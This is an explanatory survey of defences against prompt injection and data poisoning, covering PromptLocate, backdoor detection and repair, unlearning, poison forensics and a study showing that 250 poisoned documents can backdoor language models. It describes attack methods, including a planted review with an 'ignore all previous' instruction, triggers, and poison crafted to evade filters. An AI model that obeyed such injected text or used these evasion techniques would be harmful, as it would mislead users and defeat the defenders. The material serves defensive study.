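Suppose a shop asks a language model to summarise reviews of a pair of headphones. An attacker posts a review telling the model to ignore its instructions and say that the headphones are useless. This attack is called prompt injection. If the model follows the planted instruction, the summary is wrong, whatever the other reviews say. A system that could find and delete the planted text could still summarise the genuine reviews.

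*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for finding the injected instruction in a flagged text. The method builds on DataSentinel, a detector that tells a language model to repeat a secret string of characters and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the string, the text probably contains an instruction that the model obeyed instead. DataSentinel's developers alternated between generating texts that evaded the detector and training it on them, much as in adversarial training with images.

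DataSentinel worked well on whole documents, but in one test it missed 81% of the contaminated segments when it examined them separately. A fragment such as "ignore all previous" may not divert a model on its own. Jia and colleagues retrained the detector on fragments, which lowered the miss rate to 63%, still far too high to locate planted text by checking one segment at a time.

PromptLocate checks segments together. It first splits each sentence between neighbouring words whose meanings differ greatly, as measured by the numbers a language model uses to represent them. It then looks for the shortest opening part of the document that sets off the detector. Suppose there are eight segments and the planted instruction becomes recognisable in the sixth. Segments 1 to 4 pass, 1 to 6 set off the detector, and 1 to 5 pass, so PromptLocate marks segment 6. It sets that segment aside and repeats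 the search until the remaining text passes.

This may leave behind text that the attacker planted for the instruction to work on. For example, the attacker might tell the model to translate a sentence about a railway timetable. The sentence contains no instruction, so the detector is unlikely to flag it, but it doesn't belong among reviews of headphones. PromptLocate tests for this with a small language model. If $A$ is the clean text so far, $B$ the suspect passage and $C$ the text after it, the score is

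$$\log P(C \mid A) - \log P(C \mid A, B),$$

where both probabilities also take account of the user's original instruction. A positive score means that the timetable makes the following text about headphones less likely. PromptLocate removes the shortest passage with a positive score if the detector accepts the text without it. In one test, this step raised a measure of the overlap between the located text and the planted text from 0.89 to 0.97.

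### How much of the original task comes back

Jia and colleagues ran the original tasks on clean documents, on contaminated ones, and on contaminated ones after removing the text PromptLocate had located. The last column of the table shows the improvement from removal divided by the loss the attack caused. The first three tasks are ordinary text tasks, and the others use agents, which are language models that can operate software tools.

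| Task | No attack | Under attack | After removal | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising text | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 100% |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 89% |
| Detecting spam | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 70% |
| Travel agent | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 93% |
| Office agent | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 87% |
| Slack messaging agent | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 32% |

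Removal works well for most tasks. Jia and colleagues report that it generally preserves 85% to 100% of the original performance, and about 80% for the Slack agent. But the Slack agent kept 69% of its performance under attack without removal, so removal recovered only about a third of the lost performance.

In the Slack test, removal still cut the attacker's success score from 0.92 to 0.05, even though PromptLocate found only 73% of the planted words. Jia and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the planted text that remained. A few leftover fragments may disrupt the user's task even if they are too few to make the model carry out the attacker's.

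Locating the planted text can also help a company find the attacker. In a test with reviews of 30 products, Jia and colleagues split a planted prompt across three of the ten reviews for each product. The standard detector, checking each review separately, missed 69% of the malicious reviews and wrongly flagged 60% of the genuine ones. PromptLocate missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1%. It took about 11 seconds per document on a modest graphics processor, but this use doesn't require much speed.

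PromptLocate also did well against eight attacks designed to evade it, such as scattering full stops through the planted text or putting the data before the instruction. After removal, the attacker's success score was at most 0.09. However, Jia and colleagues designed these attacks themselves, and some of the same researchers had developed DataSentinel. Every test began with a document already known to be contaminated, but if an attacker evades the detector, nobody runs PromptLocate. There is also no instruction for PromptLocate to find in a review that merely lies about the headphones.

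### How errors multiply along the chain

Suppose a detector flags 90% of contaminated documents, the next program locates the planted text in 80% of those, and removing it produces a correct answer in 90% of the cases where it was located. The share of contaminated documents that end with a correct answer is

$$0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.648,$$

or about 65%. Each stage looks fairly reliable on its own, but together they fail more than a third of the time. For the whole chain to succeed 90% of the time with three equally good stages, each would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

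The failures also have different consequences. Out of 1,000 contaminated documents, the detector misses 100, and the model processes them as if they were clean. In another 180, the system detects the contamination but can't locate it, so it can still withhold an answer or refer the document to a person. The remaining 72 failures may be the hardest to notice, because the system has removed something and returned an answer that appears repaired.

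Published repair rates often leave out detection errors. PromptLocate reports a score of 0.88 for judging whether a text is positive, on the assumption that the detector has caught every contaminated document. If the detector caught only 90%, and the score on the missed documents stayed at 0.40, the average would fall to about 0.83.

Multiplying rates from separate tests can also give an overly optimistic result. Each rate should be measured on the documents that passed the previous stage, which may differ from those in a separate test. PromptLocate uses a version of DataSentinel to locate planted text, so wording that nearly evades DataSentinel may also be unusually hard to locate.

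Clean documents also go through the chain if the detector flags them by mistake. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are contaminated and the false-positive rate is 1%. The detector then sends 9,990 clean documents for repair. If unnecessary deletions make the answer wrong for 5% of them, the system loses about 500 correct answers for clean documents while producing 648 correct answers for contaminated ones.

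## How is a poisoned model repaired once poisoning is detected?

The most direct repair is to delete the poisoned examples and train the model again. Engineers can also correct the examples, train the model to ignore a backdoor's trigger, or, in joint training, remove the participants who sent bad updates. The choice depends largely on what the engineers still have, since someone who downloaded a finished model has no training data to clean.

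### Finding poison in a network's activations

If the trigger is a paper note, a backdoored model classifies stop signs with the note as speed limit signs, but it does so because of the note, not the features it uses to recognize genuine speed limit signs. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues used this difference to find the poisoned examples.

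The method first trains a network on all the data, including the poisoned examples. It then runs every training photograph through the network and records the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the network calculates its answer. For each label, it condenses the activations to ten numbers per photograph and divides the photographs into two groups with k-means, a standard algorithm.

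K-means always produces two groups, even if every photograph is clean. The engineer tests whether a group is poisoned by training another model without it and using that model to classify the group. Suppose that of 200 suspect photographs labelled "speed limit", the new model classifies 4 as "speed limit" and 180 as "stop". The ratio is 4/180, or about 0.02, and the method treats anything below 1 as poison. The test also shows the photographs' true class, in this case "stop". In the experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

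When a tenth of the handwritten digits were poisoned, the method correctly classified 99.97% of the images as clean or poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs and film reviews. It also worked when Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, which could have led k-means to separate the digits from one another instead of separating poisoned images from clean ones.

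One repair method gives the poisoned examples their true labels and continues training on those examples alone. In a test on a model trained on images of digits, a third of them poisoned, this took 14 passes through the data, compared with 80 for training from scratch. The repair reduced the error rate for each digit from between 31% and 35% to at most 1.6%. These rates combine clean images and images with the trigger, so they don't measure the backdoor's success rate directly. Most of the earlier errors were presumably on images with the trigger, because a backdoored model does well on clean images.

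### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also looked inside the network, but they gave each image a score instead of dividing the images into groups. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of numbers that represents image $x_i$ in one of the network's later layers, and $\hat{R}$ the average over all images with the same label. The program finds the direction $v$ in which these representations vary most, and calculates

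$$\tau_i = \left((R(x_i)-\hat{R})\cdot v\right)^2.$$

A few hundred poisoned images that all differ from the clean ones in the same way stretch the class in one direction, and $v$ tends to point that way. If 95 clean images lie near 0 along this direction and five poisoned ones lie near 10, the average is 0.5, so the clean images score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90.

The program deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch. It deletes 1.5 times as many images from each class as the engineer thinks the attacker could have added at most. It does this for every class because the engineer doesn't know which one the attacker chose. If the engineer's estimate for CIFAR-10 is 250 images, the program deletes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. If the estimate is right, at least 3,500 of these are clean, which is 7% of the clean training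 data.

The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 clean training images. The trigger was a single pixel or a small shape. The last column shows how often a network trained only on clean data also assigned images with the trigger to the attacker's class.

| Attacker's class | Poisoned images added | Backdoor success before | Poisoned images left | Backdoor success after | Clean network |
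|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat, another trigger | 250 | 98.6% | 0 | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Deer | 500 | 99.9% | 0 | 1.6% | 1.0% |

The repair removed almost all of the backdoor's effect, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93% despite the deletions. The 8.3% in the fourth row isn't left over from the backdoor, because the clean network made nearly as many of the same mistakes.

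In the first row, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, too few to plant the backdoor again. The images a filter misses won't always be harmless. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which tested models that process program code, every attack succeeded 100% of the time with only 1% of the data poisoned. A filter that removed four-fifths of a 5% poisoning would leave about 1%.

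Tran and colleagues also proved when this kind of filter is sure to work. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of a class, $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ the average representations of its clean and poisoned images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The filter can separate the two groups if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart if 5% of the class is poisoned and about 24 apart if 1% is, so it is harder to obtain for small attacks. The 6 in the formula is a loose constant, and the filter may well work with less separation.

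### Poison designed to pass the filter

Both methods work only if the poisoned examples look unusual inside the network. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images that show no visible trigger and carry plausible labels. The researchers tested the spectral filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and even specified which class to examine. The filter flagged 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter caught about half of the poisoned images. Picking 135 images at random would have caught about 17.

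An attacker can also add "cover samples", which carry the trigger but have the correct label. If some stop signs with notes are labelled "stop", the note alone no longer predicts "speed limit", and the poisoned images become harder to separate from the clean ones. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that cover samples completely defeated a different family of defences, which rely on a model learning poisoned examples before clean ones.

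The most systematic attack on data filters is by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. The attacker wants the model to make more errors on ordinary inputs, which Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, call indiscriminate poisoning. The attacks had to get past five filters. Two remove examples that are far from their class average, one measuring distance in all directions and the other only along the line between the two classes' averages. A third removes examples that the trained model fits badly, a fourth those that lie outside the data's main directions of variation, and the last those that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

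An attacker can easily fool the nearest-neighbour filter by placing six identical examples in an empty region. Each then has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so none looks isolated. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, an attacker can put all the poison on two points without weakening the attack.

Filters based on class averages are harder to evade, because a few examples barely move an average. The attacker instead calculates the most damaging positions within these filters' limits. To get past the filter that removes badly fitted examples, the attacker chooses a bad model for the defender to end up with, then looks for poisoned examples that fit this model well, so that they don't stand out after training.

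With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of film reviews from 12% to 29%, even though each data filter discarded 5% of every class, which was more examples than the attacker had added. The results varied a lot between datasets. One of the attacks raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but barely affected a classifier that tells the digit 1 from 7. Earlier work had proved that no small attack could do much damage to that digit classifier if the defender used both filters based on class averages.

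Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure. They also attacked only linear classifiers, where the attacker knows in advance exactly how each example will be represented. A neural network learns its representation during training, and Chen and colleagues argue that this makes clustering hard to evade, because the attacker doesn't control the network's design or settings and would need poison that produces the right activations under all of them. Their argument is sensible, but the hidden-trigger attack shows that poison can blend in with clean data inside a neural network too.

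Developers have responded with more elaborate filters. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these, SPECTRE, as a successor to the spectral filter. It examines several directions of variation and estimates which label the attacker chose. Simple filters are still worth using, because the ones Koh and colleagues tested stopped the older attacks they tried, which were designed without any filter in mind. A limit on how far a training point can be from its class average was especially important, because without one an attacker can move a linear model as far as desired by placing poisoned points far enough away.

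### Correcting examples instead of deleting them

Deleting suspect examples also deletes whatever useful information they contain, which matters most for rare classes. If only the labels are wrong, the engineer can keep the examples and correct the labels. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) does this by comparing each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours.

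Suppose a training email is labelled "genuine", but nine of the ten most similar emails are labelled "spam". If the threshold for relabelling is 80% agreement, the program changes the label to "spam". If only seven of the ten were labelled "spam", it would leave the label alone. This method works best on examples far from the boundary between the classes. A strong attacker is likely to change the labels of those examples, because that does the most damage.

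Paudice and colleagues tested the method on tumour measurements, the digits 1 and 7, and spam. Changing 20% of the labels multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on tumours, 6.0 on digits and 4.5 on spam. After relabelling, the error rate on tumours and spam was about the same as without an attack, and only slightly higher on digits. The method also changed some correct labels, so it made the classifier slightly worse when there was no attack.

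These experiments used a threshold of 50%. With only two classes, at least half of the neighbours always share a label, so every example received its neighbours' majority label. At that setting, the method smooths all the labels and hardly detects anything.

The method also used trusted examples to choose the number of neighbours. Each experiment had 100 training examples and 100 trusted ones, and a defender with that many trusted examples could train on them instead. Relabelling would be more useful if a small trusted set could clean a much larger collection. Paudice and colleagues left coordinated attacks for later work. If an attacker changed most of the labels in one neighbourhood, the method would change the remaining correct labels to match.

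Changing labels doesn't restore pictures that an attacker has altered. *PD-AutoR* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neural network that detects poisoned examples and restores them before anyone trains a model on them. The network learns partly from the poisoned examples it will later restore, which is called transductive learning. It is a transformer, which calculates how much weight to give each part of an example when processing the others. It is meant to find the damaged areas without information about the attacker's method.

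The developers report high accuracy for both detection and restoration, but they call their results "preliminary". Restoring examples is attractive if deleting them would leave too little data, but a bad restoration adds a false example that looks clean, which is a risk that deletion doesn't carry. For a backdoor, the label must also be correct. If the network removes the note from a stop sign but leaves the label "speed limit", the restored photograph teaches the model that ordinary stop signs are speed limits.

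### Training a model to ignore the trigger

Neural Cleanse, the early backdoor scanner, can also repair a model, and it doesn't need the poisoned training data. For each class $t$, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_x L\left(f\left((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta\right),\, t\right) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels the patch covers, and $\Delta$ gives their new colours. The symbol $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss $L$ is low when the model $f$ outputs $t$. The last term penalises large masks, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the loss.

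Making a clean model classify every photograph as a "speed limit" sign takes a large patch, because the patch has to hide most of what is in the photograph. If a backdoor targets that class, a much smaller patch can be enough. Suppose the smallest patches that work for five classes cover 60, 70, 75, 80 and 9 pixels. The median size is 70 pixels and the median distance from it is 10, but the last patch is 61 pixels smaller than the median. Neural Cleanse flags that patch's class as the attacker's target and treats the patch as a reconstruction of the trigger.

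To repair the model, the engineer pastes the patch onto clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model a little more. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this training includes many stop signs with something like the trigger on them, all labelled "stop".

This works only if the trigger is a small patch and the backdoor has one target class. In the digit experiments by Chen and colleagues, the trigger made the model read each digit as the next one up. Such a trigger doesn't send every image to the same class, so the search may find no outlier. The search may also miss a trigger that changes the colours of the whole photograph, because no small patch reproduces it.

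*AntidoteRT* (2022) tested Neural Cleanse on DFST, an attack that transforms images in a more complex way than adding a patch. Neural Cleanse produced the right answer for only 10% of the poisoned inputs. The paper's new method detected more than 88% of them, but its standard correction repaired just 4%. An experimental version of the correction, trained on poisoned inputs with their correct labels, repaired about 20%. These figures cover a single difficult attack and probably understate how well Neural Cleanse works on the small patches it was designed for.

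### Expelling participants from joint training

In federated learning, the server has no access to the training examples, so it can't delete or relabel them. But it can stop accepting updates from participants suspected of being malicious. *STDLens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that does this for models that detect objects in images. Wei and Liu, whose survey named the three strategies, both worked on it.

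The server can divide the updates into two groups and expel the participants in the smaller one, but this removes the honest participants if attackers are in the majority. That can happen by chance, because the server usually picks only some participants for each round. In one round of the experiments, six of the ten chosen participants were malicious. If 20 of 100 participants are malicious and the server picks ten at random, attackers outnumber honest participants in only about one round in 250, but the chance of this happening at least once in 200 rounds is 54%.

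STDLens therefore also compares each participant's updates over time. Attackers keep pushing the model towards the same mistake, so their updates resemble one another, while an honest participant's updates vary more from round to round. The system treats the group with less variation as suspicious. It puts participants whose updates fall between the two groups on a watchlist and removes them if this happens repeatedly.

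Chow and colleagues measured how well the model found people in photographs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score was 52.43 without an attack. It fell to 18.06 when 20% of participants trained on boxes of the wrong size and in the wrong place, but was 52.19 with STDLens. On another set of photographs, the same attack reduced the score from 63.49 to 28.73, and STDLens brought it back to 61.71. They also report that STDLens withstood three kinds of adaptive attack they designed themselves.

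STDLens expels the attackers but doesn't directly undo the damage. Honest updates gradually repair the model during the remaining rounds, so the repair works if the server catches the attackers early, but not if training is nearly over.

Suppose the server discovers in round 190 that a participant has been sending poisoned updates since round 5. The safest repair is to return to the model from before round 5 and repeat the training without the attacker, but every honest participant would then have to redo nearly all of its work. Subtracting the attacker's updates from the model isn't enough, because the honest participants calculated their later updates from a model that already contained the poison.

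*FedRecover* (2022) reduces this work by using updates that the server saved during the original training. From these, the server can estimate much of what the honest participants would have sent, so they don't have to recalculate everything. The paper reports that this recovers an accurate model efficiently, but it leaves open how well the method would withstand an attacker who plans for detection and recovery as well as training. Such an attacker might, for example, try to make the saved updates misleading.

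The records also take up a lot of space. One update for a common object detector is 246.9 megabytes, according to Chow and colleagues. If ten participants each send an update in each of 200 rounds, the server has to store about 494 gigabytes. *PDLRecover* (2025) extends recovery to joint training without a central server, where no single machine would normally hold all these records.

### What each repair needs

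| Method | Original training data | Trusted clean examples | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Yes | No | Another model to test the suspect groups, then further training |
| Spectral signatures | Yes | No, but a limit on the amount of poison | Training the model again from scratch |
| Relabelling by neighbours | Yes | Yes, to choose the number of neighbours | Comparing examples, then ordinary training |
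| Neural Cleanse | No | Yes | A search for each class, then brief retraining |
| STDLens | No, only the updates | No | Regular analysis of the updates |
| FedRecover | No, only the saved updates | No, but a list of the attackers | Storage and partial retraining |

A company that trained its own small classifier can use most of these methods, and retraining the classifier is cheap. Retraining a large language model from scratch could cost as much as the original training. Filtering is more practical for the much smaller fine-tuning dataset, because the developer only has to repeat the fine-tuning.

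According to Wu and colleagues, people who download a finished model have only the model and perhaps a small set of clean examples. Of the methods in the table, they can use only Neural Cleanse. If it flags the model without producing a usable trigger, they have to prune and fine-tune the model instead, or replace it.

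## When is detection not enough to make repair possible?

A correct alarm leads to a repair only if a right answer exists and the detector supplies enough information to find it. Wei and Liu describe three situations in which a system can detect a problem but can't repair it automatically. Some faults are hard even for human experts to repair. Others can be repaired, but the detector has no way to do it. In the third situation, the repair depends on details that the detector can't supply, such as which training examples are poisoned. This situation is especially dangerous because an engineer can delete most of the poisoned examples, retrain the model and still have a backdoor.

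### No right answer to restore

Wei and Liu give spam and out-of-distribution inputs as examples of faults that are hard even for experts. Once a filter has recognised an email about a fake lottery prize, all it can usefully do is delete it, because there is no honest message to recover. Spam disguised to get past the filter is different because it has a correct label, "spam", which a better filter could return.

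An out-of-distribution input, such as the apple that a classifier of animals and vehicles labelled a bird, may have no right label among the model's options. The classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, so one class has to come first even when every class is wrong. Cleaning the photograph won't help, and a purifier trained only on animals and vehicles may make the apple look more like a bird, which would make the classifier more confident in its mistake. The altered stop sign is different because "stop" was the right answer before the attack and is still one of the options.

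The claim about experts needs some qualification, because Wei and Liu also recommend calling in experts for out-of-distribution data. A person can recognize an apple, but the system has no class for it. Engineers can add a class and retrain the model, which will help with the next apple. If mud covers the lens, however, the photograph contains no evidence of which sign the car is approaching, and even an expert can only guess. The driver would need evidence from another source, such as a map.

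Whether to abstain depends on the costs. Let $C$ be the cost of a wrong answer, $A$ the cost of abstaining and $p$ the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering costs $(1-p)C$ on average, so abstaining is better when

$$p < 1 - \frac{A}{C}.$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as abstaining, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. For the apple, $p$ is zero, so abstaining is better whenever it is less bad than a mistake. Making the classifier better at telling birds from frogs wouldn't change this. Such cases are hard to recognise because a classifier's confidence can be a very poor estimate of $p$, as it was for the digit classifier given random noise.

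### Details that a detector should pass on

If a fault is repairable but the detector can't repair it, the problem is a gap in the system's design. With feature squeezing, this gap can be small. In the earlier example, the classifier correctly classified the squeezed copy as "stop", but the detector used that answer only to calculate its score. A system that kept the answer could offer "stop" provisionally without any further calculation. Someone would have to test how often such answers are right, because squeezing also disturbs some clean photographs.

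The table shows what different repairs need in addition to the alarm.

| Alarm | Further details needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| An image is altered | The altered region, or the answers on cleaned copies | Mask the region or choose among the answers |
| A document contains a planted instruction | Where the planted text begins and ends | Delete that text and keep the rest |
| A training set is poisoned | Which examples, and if possible their true labels | Delete or relabel them and train again |
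| A model has a backdoor | The trigger and what it makes the model do | Train on inputs with the trigger and the right answers |
| A participant is attacking joint training | Who it is and when the attack began | Expel the participant and repeat the later rounds |

Microsoft's scanner for language models is described as a detector, but it could also help with repair because it can sometimes reconstruct a working trigger. An engineer could add that trigger to ordinary prompts, pair them with good answers and fine-tune the model on them, much as Neural Cleanse does with images. This might not work, but it would be worth trying before discarding an expensive model. An engineer can't try this with a scanner that only flags a model as suspicious.

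How much detail a repair needs also depends on the number of possible labels. With two classes, knowing that a label is wrong is enough to correct it, but with ten classes, nine candidates remain. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, saw this effect in medical images labelled as tissue with or without cancer. One method they tested pushes a model away from its current answers on examples known to be poisoned. It worked well on these images even when much of the poison was still unidentified, because moving away from the wrong label meant moving towards the right one.

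### When only some of the poison is known

A detector may also show that something is wrong without identifying the corrupted data with much confidence. Wei and Liu cite Wei's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Resilient and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2022), on this problem. Engineers can't find the corrupted data by trial and error, because even if they know that exactly 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, the number of possible sets of 500 has more than 1,200 digits.

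An engineer often knows only some of the contaminated examples. Machine unlearning seems a natural way to use this knowledge, because it changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) recounts that researchers proposed unlearning in 2015 and that it became more important with the European Union's "right to be forgotten". When someone asks a company to delete their record, the company knows exactly which record to remove. Retraining without that record gives the ideal result, and most unlearning methods are designed to reach the same result with less computation.

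Retraining isn't ideal if the list is incomplete, because the new model learns from whatever poison is left. Goel and colleagues call the task of repairing a model in this situation corrective unlearning. Let $S_m$ be the set of manipulated examples and $S_f$ the part that the engineer has identified. The difficulty depends on the fraction

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

A good method should restore the right answers on affected inputs, such as photographs with the trigger, even when $\alpha$ is small. It should also leave accuracy on other inputs unchanged.

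In one test, Goel and colleagues planted a backdoor in 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, by turning about three pixels white in the bottom right corner of each image and giving all 500 the same label. They then gave five repair methods between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images. Retraining from scratch produced no improvement on images with the trigger if it received fewer than 80% of the poisoned images. Just over 100 remaining poisoned images, about 0.2% of the training set, were enough to plant the backdoor again.

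In one of the spectral-signature experiments, the filter missed a similar share of the poison, but the 57 leftover images weren't enough to plant the backdoor again. This suggests that the number of poisoned images left matters more than the share removed. But the number isn't the only factor. Goel and colleagues report similar trends when they poisoned only 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images, where a filter that removed 80% of the poison would leave 20. Their trigger may have been easier to learn.

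Results differed for wrong labels without a trigger. Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in the training set. Retraining improved steadily as the method received more of the mislabelled images. This makes sense because the remaining correct labels contradict the wrong ones, whereas no clean image contradicts a trigger that appears only in poisoned images.

### Repairing the parameters instead of the data

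Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 50 of the 500 poisoned images. SSD doesn't retrain the model. It compares how much each parameter matters for the known poisoned examples with how much it matters for the rest of the data, then shrinks the parameters for which this ratio is unusually high. For the backdoor, a few parameters had ratios as high as about 800, so SSD could shrink those and leave most of the network alone. The 50 known images were enough to find these parameters, so the other 450 didn't have to be identified.

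SSD had no effect on the confusion between cats and dogs, which seems to have been spread across much of the network, as no parameter had a ratio above 200. SSD also reduced accuracy on other CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points, from 90.5% to about 82%, which is a large loss for removing a backdoor that may never be used.

Later work has reduced that loss of accuracy. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of SSD that is less sensitive to outliers, and reported that it lost 1.41% accuracy on average, compared with 5.68% for the original. But *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still says existing methods degrade rapidly when the engineer has identified less than 80% of the bad data. SSD's success with a simple backdoor is a promising exception.

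Goel and colleagues assume that the known examples are a random sample of the poisoned data. This is reasonable if people check a random part of the data by hand, but not if a filter found the examples, because filters find the most conspicuous ones. Suppose an attacker uses a white square as one trigger and a faint pattern as another. If the filter finds only images with the square, SSD may disable the square and leave the pattern working. Goel and colleagues also didn't test attackers who knew about the repair, or lists of poisoned examples that included clean ones by mistake.

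### A complete list doesn't guarantee a cheap repair

If the engineer has identified all the poison, retraining without it works, but it can take a lot of compute. Unlearning methods that need less compute often fail even with a complete list. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested several practical methods for large neural networks in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) and found that they didn't remove the effects of several types of poisoning. They see some signs that unlearning could be useful, but conclude that the methods aren't "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining.

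*MUBox* (2025), which also assumes that the owner has identified the poison, reports slightly more favourable results. Success varied with the type and setting of the attack. In a test with flipped labels on CIFAR-10, one method preserved the model's accuracy when it had to unlearn 2,500 examples, but not when it had to unlearn 5,000. A method that works on a small attack may therefore fail on a larger one.

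### Tracing poison back from one wrong answer

Sometimes the only evidence of poisoning is a wrong answer. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for tracing that answer back to the training examples responsible. If a car fails to stop at a stop sign with a paper note on it, for example, the investigators have the photograph, $x_a$, and the wrong label, $y_a$. They also need the model and all its training data.

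Testing images one at a time wouldn't work, because a backdoor usually depends on many poisoned images and removing one hardly changes the model. When Shan and colleagues tried an established method for estimating the influence of individual examples, fewer than 69% of the images it flagged on CIFAR-10 were poisoned. On ImageNet, the method hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

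Their own method instead searches for groups of innocent images. For each training image, it estimates how the parameters would change if the model unlearned that image. It then uses k-means to divide the images into two groups by these changes.

To test a group, the program fine-tunes the original model $F$ to give every class the same probability on images from that group, while keeping its answers on the rest. The result is a new model, $F^-$, which has roughly forgotten the group. The program treats the group as innocent if

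$$\ell(F(x_a), y_a) \ge \ell(F^-(x_a), y_a),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is low when a model is confident in the wrong label. The inequality means that forgetting the group has not made the model less confident in its mistake. The program sets the innocent group aside, divides the remaining images again and continues until it can't rule out any more.

In a test on CIFAR-10, the original model's average loss was 0.09 (about 91% confidence in the wrong label). The loss was 0.02 (about 98%) after the model forgot an innocent group and 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it forgot a poisoned group, so the test clearly distinguished the groups. The search took about three rounds for this backdoor and about eleven for an attack whose poisoned images had plausible labels and were harder to separate from clean ones.

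Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 wrong answers for each. At least 98.4% of the examples the program flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The slowest search took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. Spectral signatures did much worse on some of the same attacks. When the trigger was a pair of glasses in photographs of faces, only 43.2% of the images they flagged were poisoned, compared with 99.5% for the program.

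The poison that the program missed in the glasses attack was also unusually weak. When Shan and colleagues repeated the attack without those images, its success rate fell by only 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points when they left out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images. The tracing program looks for examples that contribute to the wrong answer, so those it misses tend to contribute little, which is an important advantage over a filter that looks for unusual data.

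Attackers gained little from knowing the method. They tried moving poisoned images closer to clean ones, adding decoys and splitting the poison into separate groups. In the detailed results, at least 94% of the flagged examples were poisoned whenever the attack worked at all. Disguising the poison also weakened it. In one face-recognition test, the strongest disguise that left the attack working reduced its success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the share of flagged images that were poisoned fell only to 95.9%.

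The list is accurate enough for deleting data, but using it to blame a supplier requires more care. In the CIFAR-10 test, about 5,000 training images were poisoned. At the reported rates, the program would flag about 4,970 images, including 25 clean ones. Shan and colleagues also warn that an attacker might craft an input that causes the program to implicate an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result, and the company would need reliable records of where each example came from.

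Tracing finds only the poison behind the wrong answer that the investigators start with. If the attacker planted another backdoor for a different purpose, it may remain in the model if nobody has used it yet. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends tracing to joint training, where the aim is to identify the malicious participants.

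### Four hundred documents left over

Suppose an attacker plants 2,000 poisoned documents in the training text for a new language model, and a filter catches 80% of them. The remaining 400 may be more than enough to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents could do so in every model they tested, regardless of size.

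The study covered 72 models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest were trained on 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

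Souly and colleagues measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 for every model size, but 100 documents weren't enough. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may explain why the extra clean text didn't dilute the attack.

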